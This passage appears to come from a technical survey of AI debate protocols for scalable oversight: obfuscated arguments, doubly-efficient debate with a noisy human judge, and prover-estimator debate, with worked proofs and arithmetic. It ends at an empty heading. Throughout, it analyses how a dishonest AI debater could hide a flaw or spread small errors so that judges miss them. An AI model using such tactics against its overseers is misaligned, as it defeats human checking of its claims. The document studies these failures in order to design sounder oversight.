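An honest expert may believe a conclusion because of intuition and shortcuts that a layperson has no reason to trust. To convince the judge, the expert has to replace these real reasons with a longer explicit argument, which can look as contrived as a liar's. Prover-estimator debate deals with this problem by rejecting every argument that is too sensitive to small errors, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that this excludes some correct ones.

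Li and colleagues proved that better debate rules can't solve the problem if the judge is a black box, meaning that others can learn the judge's opinions only by asking questions. Suppose an AND tree has q^d leaves, all of them true, and each leaf requires a different question to the judge. Someone who may ask only m questions will leave most of a large tree unchecked, and at least one leaf will have at most an m/q^d chance of being checked. If that leaf were false, the whole claim would be false, but the chance of accepting it would differ by at most m/q^d from the chance of accepting the true one.

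For 1,000 questions and 20 levels of width 2, the difference is at most 0.1% (my arithmetic). The bound holds even if an honest challenger helps the judge and they can see the whole tree. So for arguments of this form, no protocol can do much better than following a random path. The authors conclude that progress on trees like these requires knowing more about human judgement than just the answers to individual questions.

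### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

Irving and colleagues showed that debate under optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, but they assumed that the debaters could find a flaw in an argument of any size. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can only run polynomial-time computations, people can trust only conclusions in a smaller class called MA. They offer this as an analogy from complexity theory, without a formal proof.

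MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power and may lie, sends Arthur a single written proof. Arthur must check it in polynomial time, but he may make random choices, such as which parts to check. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if some proof convinces Arthur with probability at least 2/3 when the correct answer is yes, and no proof convinces him with probability above 1/3 when it is no. MA is like NP with a checker who can toss coins. It has no back-and-forth between opponents, and the proof must be short enough for Arthur to read.

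Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could confirm a conclusion by exploring a few branches of an argument far too large for anyone to write down. If the debaters can't locate flaws, this is convincing only when a random search would have found a mistake if there were one. The argument then has to be small compared with the computation available, or so robust that its conclusion could be false only if many steps were wrong. But with enough computation to check every step, the debaters could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them.

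A reader of their post proposed a version of this in which both debaters write complete arguments in advance and then quote passages from each other. The reply was that this method would work for any argument short enough to write down, so it would handle problems in MA rather than all of PSPACE.

Barnes and Christiano thought this limit would matter in practice. Experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could support with an argument that a layperson can check step by step. In the interview with Filan, Barnes gave the example of a heuristic that an AI system relies on because it worked on all the training data. If the system cites this heuristic in a debate, nobody can check it without going back through the data, and doing so for every such claim would take far too much work.

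The damage depends on how closely the explanation for the judge matches the system's own concepts. If it matches well, the system may see at once which part of a false explanation is wrong, just as someone who understands the relevant mathematics may quickly spot a false lemma. Even then, Barnes and Christiano note, the system has to convince the judge that it would have noticed any flaw.

### Could the debaters expose a hidden flaw indirectly?

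Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that the factoring argument would probably not fool a judge for long. The honest debater might be able to explain that finding prime factors is hard, while checking a proof about a primality test is much easier. A challenger's failure to find a mistake in that proof would then be good evidence that it is correct, whereas failure to find a factor would be very weak evidence that the number is prime. But they could see no such distinctive feature in the physics arguments. They also note that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

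Another reader suggested holding a debate about whether an argument looks designed to hide a flaw. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that the honest debater probably couldn't win it. Someone who has solved many physics problems may sense that an approach will get messy, but this feeling comes from experience and doesn't break down into steps that a layperson can check. The dishonest debater doesn't need to fool the expert, as long as the expert can't explain the suspicion to the judge.

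In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024) explored whether the challenger could test if the defender knows the answers it gives. In their model, an AI system can answer some questions that people can't, and has to say "I don't know" to others. Suppose the system solves a problem in t steps, and explaining any one of them to a person takes another t steps. A complete explanation takes t² steps, but a debate that explains only the disputed step takes 2t. For t = 1,000, this reduces a million steps to 2,000 (own arithmetic). The saving disappears if the defender gives confident answers to questions that neither debater can answer, because the challenger may then have to check every step.

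The proposed test uses related questions with a hidden solution, called a trapdoor. In the factoring example, the challenger multiplies two primes and asks a copy of the defender that has not seen the debate whether the product has a factor in some range. The challenger knows the answer because it chose the primes. If the copy gives a confident wrong answer, the challenger can continue the debate on that question and win. If the copy says it doesn't know, the challenger has to return to the original argument.

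This works only if the challenger can produce such questions and the defender can't distinguish them from real ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving found problems for which the challenger can't produce them. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a short code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to an input. If a question asks for an input that gives one particular code, the challenger would have to work backwards from that code to create even one example. If the code can vary from question to question, the challenger can easily create an example by choosing an input and computing its code.

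They also considered restricting debates to problems whose opposites come up almost as often. The challenger could then choose a possible solution and ask whichever of the two opposite questions it solves. But the opposite of an easy problem can be very hard. For example, a computer can quickly check whether two points in a network are connected by a route shorter than a given length, but no efficient method is known for deciding whether they are connected by a route longer than that length that never visits the same point twice. The restriction would therefore require debaters to solve problems beyond their ability.

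A commenter objected that a dishonest defender could answer "I don't know" to every test question. The authors replied that these answers would count against the defender only if the test questions were known to be about as hard as the original ones, and they didn't know how to formalise that condition usefully.

Another commenter thought such arguments might be rare, because the liar has to spread the chance of an error over many leaves, which is easy with prime factors but may be hard for most subjects. The reply was that weaker versions are probably common. For example, a debater asked for the best design might present the best one found so far, knowing that more work would turn up a better one. In most such cases, a challenger with more computing time can win by finding the better design. Extra time helps much less with factoring, because there is almost no partial progress between knowing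 no factor and having found one. To rule out the problem, someone would have to show that such a wide gap occurs only in problems with additional structure that a debate protocol can exploit.

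## The case for writing the argument out in full and sampling a noisy judge

The challenger in a recursive debate has to choose the right subclaim at every level, and if the flaw is well hidden, each choice is a guess. If the defender instead writes out the whole argument, in steps small enough for a person to judge, the challenger can check the steps one by one and only has to choose once. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) built a method on this idea in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The method is called doubly efficient because an honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, and the judge has to look at only one step.

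One example is a language model that drafts contracts. Every passage matters, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but paying an expert to read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds the case of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted New York State laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The laws' sponsors and the legislators who voted for them didn't notice. An opponent with equal legal knowledge could have pointed to those phrases, and a judge would have had to read little else.

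### One record and one objection

The simplest version assumes a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question. The defender writes a record of every step, including a prediction of the judge's answer wherever the procedure calls for human judgement. The challenger points to one entry that supposedly doesn't follow from earlier ones. The judge reads that entry and the entries it depends on, and the challenger wins if the disputed entry is wrong. A person has to answer at most one question, however long the record is. The rules also allow cross-examination, so the judge can read selected parts of the record and the players can question separate copies of each debater.

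Suppose again that a defender's record of the million-step program goes wrong at step 700,000. All later entries may follow correctly from the wrong one, so the record can contain just one bad step. A challenger who has run the program compares the defender's record with their own and points to the first entry where they differ.

A challenger who misses the bad entry in the full record 1% of the time catches 99% of false claims, compared with 82% in a 20-level halving debate with a 1% error rate at each level. Finding one bad entry among a million may be harder than choosing between two halves, but the full record is still better for the challenger if the chance of missing the entry is below 18% (own arithmetic).

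Writing everything out also blocks the obfuscated argument about prime factors. A person can't judge in one step whether a large range contains a factor, so such a claim can't be an entry in the record. The defender would have to write out a division for every candidate, which would take about 10^308 entries for RSA-2048 (own arithmetic). The honest debater only has to write out a primality test, which is far shorter.

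### A judge who gives different answers

People often disagree about questions that have no precise answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model the judge as a stochastic oracle. For each question, the oracle answers yes with a fixed probability, and each answer is independent of earlier ones. If 75% of qualified people would say that a certain study has a clear flaw, asking the oracle once is like asking one qualified person picked at random. Because the answers are independent, the average of many answers gets close to the fixed probability.

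The debate is meant to establish what result a long procedure would give if it consulted such a judge at every step. In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The procedure is to search the literature, discard studies that the judge decides have clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine their results statistically.

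The judge's answers are random, so the conclusion is too. The correct answer to the top question is yes if the procedure concludes yes with probability above 2/3, and no if that probability is below 1/3. The theorem doesn't cover questions in between.

This definition makes human judgement the standard of truth. If most people wrongly see a flaw in a sound study, the procedure will discard the study, and even a perfect debate will reach the same result. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), random errors should average out over training. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) warns that people also share biases, which AI systems may learn to exploit.

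With a random judge, the defender can't be free to write down the judge's answers. A liar could pick convenient ones that each looked plausible, which is also why simple halving fails for random steps. The protocol therefore makes the defender state a probability and leaves the answer itself to chance:

1. At each step, the defender states the probability that the next entry is a yes, given the earlier entries.
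2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. The entry is a yes if the result is no larger than the stated probability.
3. The challenger either accepts the step or objects to the stated probability. An objection ends the debate. The judge then answers the disputed question many times, and the challenger wins if the share of yes answers is too far from the stated probability. Otherwise, the defender wins.
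4. If the challenger never objects, the last entry decides the debate.

For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which gives 0.3 after dropping the whole number. The result is random as long as one debater picks its number at random, so a dishonest defender can lie only about the probabilities. In the caffeine example, the defender might say that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a study. If the challenger objects, a group of raters looks at this one study, and the defender wins if about 75% of them see the flaw.

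### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem uses two numbers. T is the number of steps in the procedure, and K limits how strongly its conclusion depends on the judge's probabilities. The notation O(K²) means that a quantity grows no faster than some constant times K². Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there is a protocol with these properties:

- An honest debater needs O(K²T log T) computing time.
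- The judge answers O(K²) questions.
- A defender of a true claim who follows the protocol wins with a probability of at least 3/5, whatever the challenger does.
- A defender of a false claim wins with a probability of at most 2/5 against a challenger who follows the protocol.

The dishonest player is allowed unlimited computing power. The payoff gap is at least 0.2, and for a fixed K it doesn't shrink as the argument gets longer. If a margin of 60 to 40 is too small, the players can repeat the debate and take the majority verdict, which is right about 98% of the time after 101 debates (own arithmetic).

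The gap survives long arguments because each debater can make its own errors extremely rare at each step. Debaters estimate the probabilities by simulating the judge's answers many times, and the chance of a bad estimate falls exponentially with the number of simulated answers. A number that grows only with log T is therefore enough to keep this chance below 1/(50T) per step, so the chance of any bad estimate over T steps is at most 1/50. As in a recursive debate, the error rate has to fall as the argument gets longer, but here a debater can achieve this with slightly more computation.

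In the proof, a true claim starts with a 2/3 chance of success, and small errors in the stated probabilities lower that by up to 1/150. Bad estimates by the defender and unlucky samples from the judge each remove up to 2% of what is left, so the final chance is at least 0.63. The number of questions to the judge doesn't depend on T, because the judge has to be accurate about only one step.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a version of this proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This version covers the winning probabilities and the number of questions, but not the rest of the computing time. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the original paper "just a baby step".

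The theorem also assumes that the debaters can simulate human judgement accurately. I calculate from the proof's constants that, even when K is 1, an honest defender has to know to within about 0.08 percentage points what share of people would say yes. Simulating more answers doesn't help a debater whose picture of human judgement is slightly wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that the model may attribute too much power to AI systems here, and ask whether debaters with only an approximate picture of the judge would be enough.

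### Why the number of questions grows as K²

The number K comes from a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much an output can change when an input changes slightly. Suppose two judges, O and O′, differ in their probability of saying yes by at most s on any question. A procedure is K-Lipschitz at O if its probability of concluding yes changes by less than K × s when O′ replaces O:

|P(yes with O) − P(yes with O′)| < K × s.

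If a procedure picks one study at random and adopts the judge's opinion of it, a change of one percentage point in the judge's probabilities changes the result by at most one point, so K is about 1. Now suppose a procedure asks 1,000 questions and concludes yes only if every answer is yes. If the judge always says yes, the procedure always concludes yes, but if the judge says yes 99.9% of the time, it concludes yes only 37% of the time. Here K is about 1,000 (own arithmetic). For any procedure of T steps, K is at most proportional to T.

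Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of times to sample the judge at the disputed step. If p is the judge's true probability of saying yes, the share of yes answers among n independent answers differs from p by s or more with probability at most 2e^(−2ns²). This bound is 5% when n is about 1.84/s², so a precision of 0.1 takes about 185 answers and a precision of 0.01 takes about 18,400 (own arithmetic).

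Suppose errors in the stated probabilities may shift the final conclusion by at most 0.1. If K is 1, each probability has to be right to within 0.1, and 185 answers are enough to test one. If K is 10, it has to be right to within 0.01, which takes 18,400 answers, and if K is 100, the test takes about 1.8 million (own arithmetic). The number of answers grows as K² because the allowed error in each probability is proportional to 1/K, and the number of answers needed is proportional to one over the square of that error.

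The published protocol needs wider safety margins because both the debaters' estimates and the judge's sample contain errors. The judge rules for the challenger if the share of yes answers differs from the stated probability by at least 1/(600K). The challenger objects only if the difference is at least about twice as large, so that the judge will almost certainly confirm the objection. With these margins, the judge must give about 20 million × K² answers (own arithmetic). Even for K = 1, this is 20 times as many as a million-step procedure would need if it consulted the judge at every step. A tighter analysis could probably reduce the constant greatly, but for now a "constant number of queries" can be far too many.

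### When small errors recur at every step

The condition on K is meant to stop a defender from splitting a lie into small errors across all the probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that errors of about 1/T at each step can add up to a large change in the conclusion after T steps.

For example, suppose a procedure asks 10,001 different questions and returns the majority answer. The judge says yes to each question with probability 0.49, so the procedure concludes yes only about 2% of the time, and the correct answer is no. If a dishonest defender states a probability of 0.51 at every step, the procedure concludes yes about 98% of the time. The challenger can object to any of these numbers, but each is off by only 0.02. To distinguish 0.51 from 0.49 reliably, the judge has to know the share of yes answers to within 0.01, which takes about 18,400 answers. Asking the judge all 10,001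 questions would take fewer (own arithmetic).

K is about 55 in this example. With the same procedure, K would be below 4 if the judge said yes with a probability of only 0.25. The liar would then have to exaggerate the probabilities by more than 0.25 on average to change the majority, and about 120 answers could expose an error that large (own arithmetic). K therefore depends on both the decision rule and how close the decision is.

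The theorem saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. Otherwise, K² is about as large as T, and the judge answers as many questions about one disputed step as the whole procedure contains.

This restriction affects the contract example, because a contract is good only if every passage is good, and such rules have a large K. They also work badly with a noisy judge even without a debate. If one reader checks each of 1,000 passages and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones, a perfect contract almost never passes. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest making such procedures more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. With a majority vote of five readers per passage, a perfect contract passes 99% of the time, and K is about 17 (own arithmetic). Prover-estimator debate sets a comparable limit, called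 stability, at each split of an argument tree.

### The price of a complete record

The defender has to be able to write the whole record, and the challenger has to be able to check it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that some computations may not break down into steps that people can judge. It argues that the strongest form of this objection fails, because human judgement is itself a computation and, by a widely held thesis in computer science, any kind of computation can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. A weaker form remains, because a polynomial slowdown can still be enormous, as it might be for the heuristics learned from training data that Barnes described.

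Recursion would shorten the record, because the debaters would expand only the disputed step at each level. With four levels of 1,000 steps each, they would write 4,000 entries instead of 10^12, and the challenger would make four choices. If each choice had a 1% chance of error, the debate would catch 96% of false claims, compared with 67% for a halving debate over the same computation (own arithmetic). But recursion would again let a liar hide a flaw, and the challenger's chance of choosing the right step could be one in a thousand at each level.

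The guarantee therefore covers arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time. It also covers problems where the defender first has to find a solution or a supporting argument, as long as the honest player has one. These problems make up the class MA, except that the checker may also consult human judgement. Barnes and Christiano gave MA as the limit for debaters with restricted computing power. Without an opponent, the checker might have to ask people about every step, whereas the debate needs only O(K²) answers. Li and colleagues describe doubly-efficient debate as solving a narrower class of problems than recursive debate was meant to handle.

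Missed flaws can also do more harm than in the original proposal, which used debate only for training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to keep running debates after training, without human judges, and to trust the first system's answer unless the second system points out a flaw. If it misses one, the user gets a wrong answer.

### Checking without a challenger, and other later work

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AI systems with equal abilities, at least one of which has an incentive to be truthful. They replace the challenger with random checks. A single system, the prover, commits to a list of all the questions in the computation and the answers it claims the judge would give. It then uses cryptography to prove that the conclusion follows from this list, and the judge checks a few randomly chosen answers.

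This works if the computation is robust, meaning its conclusion stays the same when a small share of the answers are wrong. If a computation tolerates 1% wrong answers, a liar has to falsify more than 1% of them to change the conclusion, and 300 random checks would find at least one false answer 95% of the time (own arithmetic). The number of checks needed scales roughly with one divided by the tolerated share.

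Depth can still add to the work required, because later questions may depend on earlier answers. In the version that is secure against a prover with unlimited computing power, the number of checks also grows in proportion to the number of layers of dependent questions. This growth doesn't occur in a version that assumes the prover has limited computing power.

Random checks can't replace a challenger when a computation is fragile, meaning that its conclusion depends on every answer. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method of this kind works for all computations, because the checker would have to verify every answer in a fragile one. A challenger who knows the answers can point straight to the false one. Doubly-efficient debate therefore handles fragile computations that random checks can't, as long as the judge always gives the same answer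 to the same question. With a noisy judge, it needs a small K and loses much of this advantage.

Single-prover methods also require a lot of computation from the AI system. In the experiments of *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), a prover had to prove the result of a majority vote over many partial views of an image. For the largest computations, checking the proof took less computation than finding the result directly, but producing it took about 60 times as much. The paper also acknowledges that a simple majority needs no prover, because the checker could estimate it from about as many randomly chosen views.

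In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count every bit the judge reads, including the number that identifies the disputed entry. They prove that if an answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least about log n bits, and that letting the judge make random choices lowers this number little or not at all. A constant number of questions to people could still be enough, since most of these bits only locate the entry. But they assume a judge without noise, so their result doesn't show how many times people would have to answer the same question.

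In doubly-efficient debate, only the human answers are noisy. An algorithm compares them with the stated probability and never makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops this assumption and has a person make the comparison. Asking more people makes the share of yes answers more precise, but it doesn't correct a person who compares that share with the wrong entry in the record.

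## The case for accepting only arguments that tolerate small errors

Doubly-efficient debate makes the defender write out every step so that a liar cannot hide a flaw, but this gives up the main saving that recursion offers. Prover-estimator debate, introduced by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the recursion and does not require either player to find the flaw in a false argument. The estimator only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the prover can gain only by showing that one of these probabilities is wrong. However, the protocol rewards an honest prover well only for arguments whose conclusion changes little when the subclaims are slightly in doubt.

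The prover answers the top question and splits claims, like the defender in other recursive debates. The estimator replaces the challenger but doesn't choose where the debate continues. The prover makes that choice because the estimator could only guess when faced with an obfuscated argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing software. Finding a bug by reading code is hard, but a reviewer can often tell from the code's structure where bugs are likely, and can ask for tests. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, though even the programmer may not know where. The reviewer can assign each part a low probability of being correct, and the programmer can't show which probabilities are too low. An honest programmer can supply enough tests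 to make the code credible even if the reviewer has some doubt about each test.

### How the players score points

At the start, the prover answers the top question and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. Each level then runs as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
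2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. It can link them, for example by saying that two subclaims would probably fail together.
3. The aggregator turns these probabilities into an implied probability for the current claim. If this differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses by the same rule.
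4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the estimator's probability for it comes under scrutiny at the next level.

Suppose the estimator first gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, but its later estimates for the subclaims imply 70%. A prover who said 30% was too low gains 0.4 times that level's weight, and one who said it was too high loses the same amount. A prover who said it was about right neither gains nor loses. At the bottom level, the judge's answer replaces the implied probability.

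The weights grow by a factor ρ at each level down, so a difference with k levels to go is weighted by 1/ρ^k and one at the bottom counts in full. The protocol also draws yes or no at random using the estimator's first probability, and if the result matches the prover's top-level answer, the prover receives a small initial reward of 1/ρ^(d+1). The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

### What happens to a hidden flaw

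Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither player can tell which. The estimator can report that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. This implies that the whole claim is false, which agrees with an initial probability of zero. The prover will probably continue on a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1, or 1/q for q subclaims. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way again, each new subclaim has a 1% chance of being false, and the estimate for a true one is off by 0.01, or 1/q².

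The prover can't gain even these small amounts on average. If it says that 90% is too low, it is right nine times out of ten and stands to gain 0.1 each time. The tenth time, it has picked the false subclaim and stands to lose 0.9, so the gains and losses cancel (own arithmetic). In the dispute about the prime factors of N, the estimator can likewise say that a factor exists and spread the probability over the ranges where it might be. To gain on average, the prover would have to know something about the factor's location that the estimator didn't.

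An honest prover can face the same uncertainty. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but the estimator again treats one of them as false, with a 10% chance for each. Its estimate for the main claim is then completely wrong, while its estimate for each subclaim is off by only 0.1. Even a prover who knows all the answers can expose only that smaller error, whichever subclaim it continues on. If the next split has the same form, the error falls to 0.01.

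### How far a small error can spread

The stability ρ measures how much a decomposition allows this. Suppose that, under the estimator's probabilities, each subclaim has at most a chance e of being answered wrongly. The decomposition is ρ-stable if the aggregator then has at most a ρ × e chance of answering the claim wrongly, however the estimator links the errors. In the example above, e is 0.1 and the aggregator is certain to be wrong, so ρ is at least 10.

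An AND of q true claims has a stability of exactly q, because the estimator can make the subclaims fail one at a time, so that their chances of failure add up. An OR of q true claims has a stability of 1, because it fails only if all its subclaims fail at once, which can't be more likely than any one of them failing.

A majority vote lies between the two. If three subclaims are all true, the result changes only if at least two fail. The three chances of failure add up to at most 3e, so the chance of a change is at most half that, or 1.5e. If only two of the three are true, either one failing changes the result, so the chance is up to 2e. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a majority vote in which two thirds of the subclaims favour the right answer. With six subclaims, four of them true, one failure removes the majority, so ρ is 4.

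| Aggregator | Correct answers to the subclaims | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| AND | all q true | q |
| AND | one false, the rest true | 1 |
| OR | all q true | 1 |
| OR | all q false | q |
| Majority of three | all agree | 1.5 |
| Majority of three | two against one | 2 |
| Majority of many | two thirds on the right side | 4 |

Apart from the last row, these values are this report's own calculations from the definition. The same rule can be stable for one answer and fragile for the other. If any one reason is enough for "yes", a prover can support "yes" with a single good reason, but to support "no" it has to rule out every reason, so ρ for "no" is q.

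These values match a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this link to identify which aggregators are stable. A block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if reversed together, would reverse the aggregator's answer. Ordinary block sensitivity is the largest possible number of non-overlapping blocks. The fractional version allows blocks to overlap and gives each one a weight, but the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim can add up to no more than 1. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible under this limit.

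With three true subclaims and a majority vote, any two subclaims form a block. Each subclaim belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so each pair can have a weight of one half, for a total of 1.5. The ordinary version gives only 1, because any two of these pairs overlap. A hostile estimator can use the same weights to choose its errors. If it may be wrong about each subclaim with probability 0.1, it can make each pair fail together with probability 0.05, so the majority fails with probability 0.15 (own arithmetic).

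Because the estimator can link the errors in any way, adding more evidence of the same kind doesn't reduce ρ. A unanimous vote of 101 true subclaims has a stability of 101/51, or about 1.98, which is worse than the 1.5 for three. A stability of 1.1 would require almost all of the evidence to fail before the conclusion did, as it would if a claim had, for example, eleven good reasons in its favour and any two were enough (own arithmetic).

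Some fields already look for this kind of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention scientific meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Researchers often leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion still holds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider an argument in such fields inherently unreliable if it depends on the exact probability of a single uncertain claim.

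Unlike the number K in doubly-efficient debate, ρ applies to a single split, so an error at the leaves can grow by a factor of up to ρ^d over d levels. When the debaters halve a computation, each split is a two-way AND, so ρ is 2. Over 20 levels, the error can then grow by a factor of up to about a million, which is also the number of steps in the computation (own arithmetic).

### What the theorem guarantees

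Theorem 6.1 establishes what an honest prover can count on (completeness) and limits what a dishonest one can gain (soundness).

- Completeness: if the decomposition is ρ-stable and the prover knows the correct answer to every subclaim in it, a truthful prover has an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does and however much computing power it has.
- Soundness: for every strategy of the prover, there is an estimator with only moderately more computing power that holds the prover's average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of top-level questions it answers correctly, plus a small slack.

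Soundness doesn't require stability. A dishonest prover may choose the most fragile decomposition it can find and fill it with subclaims that nobody can answer.

For 20 levels and a stability of 1.1, an always truthful prover earns at least 0.135 on average, while one that lies on a tenth of the questions earns at most 0.122, plus the slack (own arithmetic). Training can use this difference only if it finds strategies close enough to the best ones, and a second theorem shows how close they must be.

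### Why the truthful prover gets paid

The first half of the proof follows an estimator's error down the tree. Let e_k be the estimator's error on the current claim with k levels to go. A truthful prover always continues on the subclaim where the estimate is furthest from the truth, so none of the other subclaims has an error above e_(k−1). By stability, the implied probability of the current claim is then within ρe_(k−1) of the truth. The estimator's earlier figure was off by e_k, in the direction that the prover named. The two figures therefore differ in the prover's favour by at least e_k − ρe_(k−1). With the weight of 1/ρ^k, the reward at this level is at least

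(e_k − ρe_(k−1))/ρ^k = e_k/ρ^k − e_(k−1)/ρ^(k−1).

At the bottom level, the judge gives the true answer and the prover gains e_0. The sum over all levels telescopes because each term subtracted at one level is added back at the next. Only e_d/ρ^d remains, where e_d is the error on the top question. The initial reward adds (1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1) on average. Since ρ is at least 1, the total is at least 1/ρ^(d+1).

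For example, suppose a historian's claim that a charter was written before 1300 rests on its handwriting, its seal and the people it names. Any two of these would be enough, and all three do support the date. Each is in turn supported by three true claims, and so on for three levels, so ρ is 1.5. The estimator gives the historian's claim only a 20% chance of being true, an error of 0.8.

To stay consistent, the estimator must give figures for the subclaims that also imply 20%. At least one of those figures must be off by 0.8/1.5, or 0.53, and the prover continues with that subclaim. The error can shrink to 0.36 at the next level and 0.24 at the bottom, where the judge exposes it at full weight and the prover gains 0.24.

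The estimator might instead correct most of its error after the first split by giving each subclaim a 90% chance. The implied probability of the claim is then at least 85%, compared with the earlier 20%. The difference of 0.65, weighted by 0.30, gives the prover 0.19. The remaining error of 0.1 adds at least another 0.04 further down, so the prover again gains about 0.24 (own arithmetic). At each level, the weights grow by exactly the factor by which the estimator can shrink its error, so it can't reduce the prover's gain by spreading the error more thinly or by choosing when to correct it.

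The prover's reward at one level can be negative. This can happen when an estimator is nearly right about a claim but gives wildly wrong figures for its subclaims. The prover then continues with a subclaim whose figure is wrong, and at deeper levels, where the weights are higher, it recovers at least as much as it lost.

### Why the lying prover doesn't

The second half of the proof has to show that an estimator can do well without solving the problem. The estimator's probabilities can be far from the truth as long as the prover can't tell them apart from the truth, averaged over the questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt this idea from outcome indistinguishability, a concept in theoretical computer science.

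The construction fixes the prover's strategy and starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. It then searches for a test, a short computation that can query the prover, whose average result on the estimator's answers differs from its average result on the true answers by more than some small number τ. If there is such a test, the construction adjusts the estimates to reduce the difference and searches again. It stops when no such test remains.

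This procedure is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method that improves a guess through many small corrections. A known bound on how fast it converges limits how many corrections it can make before the tests run out. The finished estimator is a simple starting guess plus those corrections, each of which consults the prover.

The prover's reward at any level is the result of a short computation that queries the prover, so it counts as one of the tests. The prover therefore earns almost the same on average as it would if the estimator's answers came from the truth. Each level has two comparisons, one for the new figures and one for the figure carried over from the level above, so the prover can gain up to 2τ per level. With one more τ for the top-level answer, the slack over 20 levels is about 41τ (own arithmetic).

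The size of the estimator grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. The estimator needs a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers to them. Two subclaims multiply the size by 64, which is harmless, but twelve multiply it by about 69 billion (own arithmetic). The protocol is therefore practical only when each claim is split into a few subclaims. The size also grows with 1/τ², where τ is the slack. To detect a prover that lies on a tenth of the questions over 20 levels, the slack has to be smaller than the reward the prover loses by lying. This makes 1/τ² about 9 million for a stability of 1.1 and about 4 trillion for 1.5 (own arithmetic).

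The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but it doesn't provide a way to train one. Each correction compares the estimates with the true answers, which nobody has for the questions debate is meant to handle. In a comment on the post, Pfau asked whether the existence of such an estimator was too weak a result to matter in practice. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models in the two roles but didn't get a well-calibrated estimator, though they don't think this refutes the theory.

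The estimator also needs access to whatever the prover knows. A reader asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what would happen if the prover knew where the flaw was and the estimator didn't. Irving replied that the model assumes two players with the same abilities, such as two copies of one system, and that the estimator should be able to see the prover's reasoning or context. A stronger or very different prover could make arguments the estimator had no defence against.

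### How the reward shrinks with depth

For a stability above 1, the guaranteed reward shrinks exponentially with the number of levels. The table shows 1/ρ^(d+1) for several cases (own arithmetic).

| Stability ρ | 5 levels | 10 levels | 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 in 1.8 | 1 in 2.9 | 1 in 7 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 86 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 2,048 | 1 in 2 million |
| 4 | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 4 trillion |

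In ordinary recursive debate, the payoff gap is 1/q^d when the challenger can only guess. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get a gap that shrinks as 1/ρ^d, which is better whenever ρ is smaller than q. For a majority vote among twelve subclaims, eight of them on the right side, ρ is 4. Six levels of such splits produce almost three million leaves, so a guessing challenger would reach a single hidden flaw about once in three million debates, while the guaranteed reward is 1/16,384 (own arithmetic). This is a large improvement, but with twelve subclaims per split the estimator would need to be enormous.

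For an AND of true claims, ρ equals q and the improvement disappears. In the halving game with a million-step program, the guaranteed reward is 1 in 2 million, about the same as the success rate of a challenger who tosses a coin at every level. That is far below the gap of 0.67 for players who can run the program and err at 1% of levels. Prover-estimator debate is meant for arguments where the challenger would have to guess, and it helps only with the stable ones among them.

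Barnes noted in the comments on the post that stability trades off against compactness. In her view, the key factor is how quickly a debate produces evidence about who is dishonest as the players explore the tree. The formula reflects this tradeoff, since an argument with a stability of 4 and five levels earns an honest prover about as much as one with a stability of 1.5 and 20 levels (own arithmetic). An honest prover may therefore do better with a short, somewhat fragile argument than with a long one that is robust at each step.

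### The error in the 2025 version

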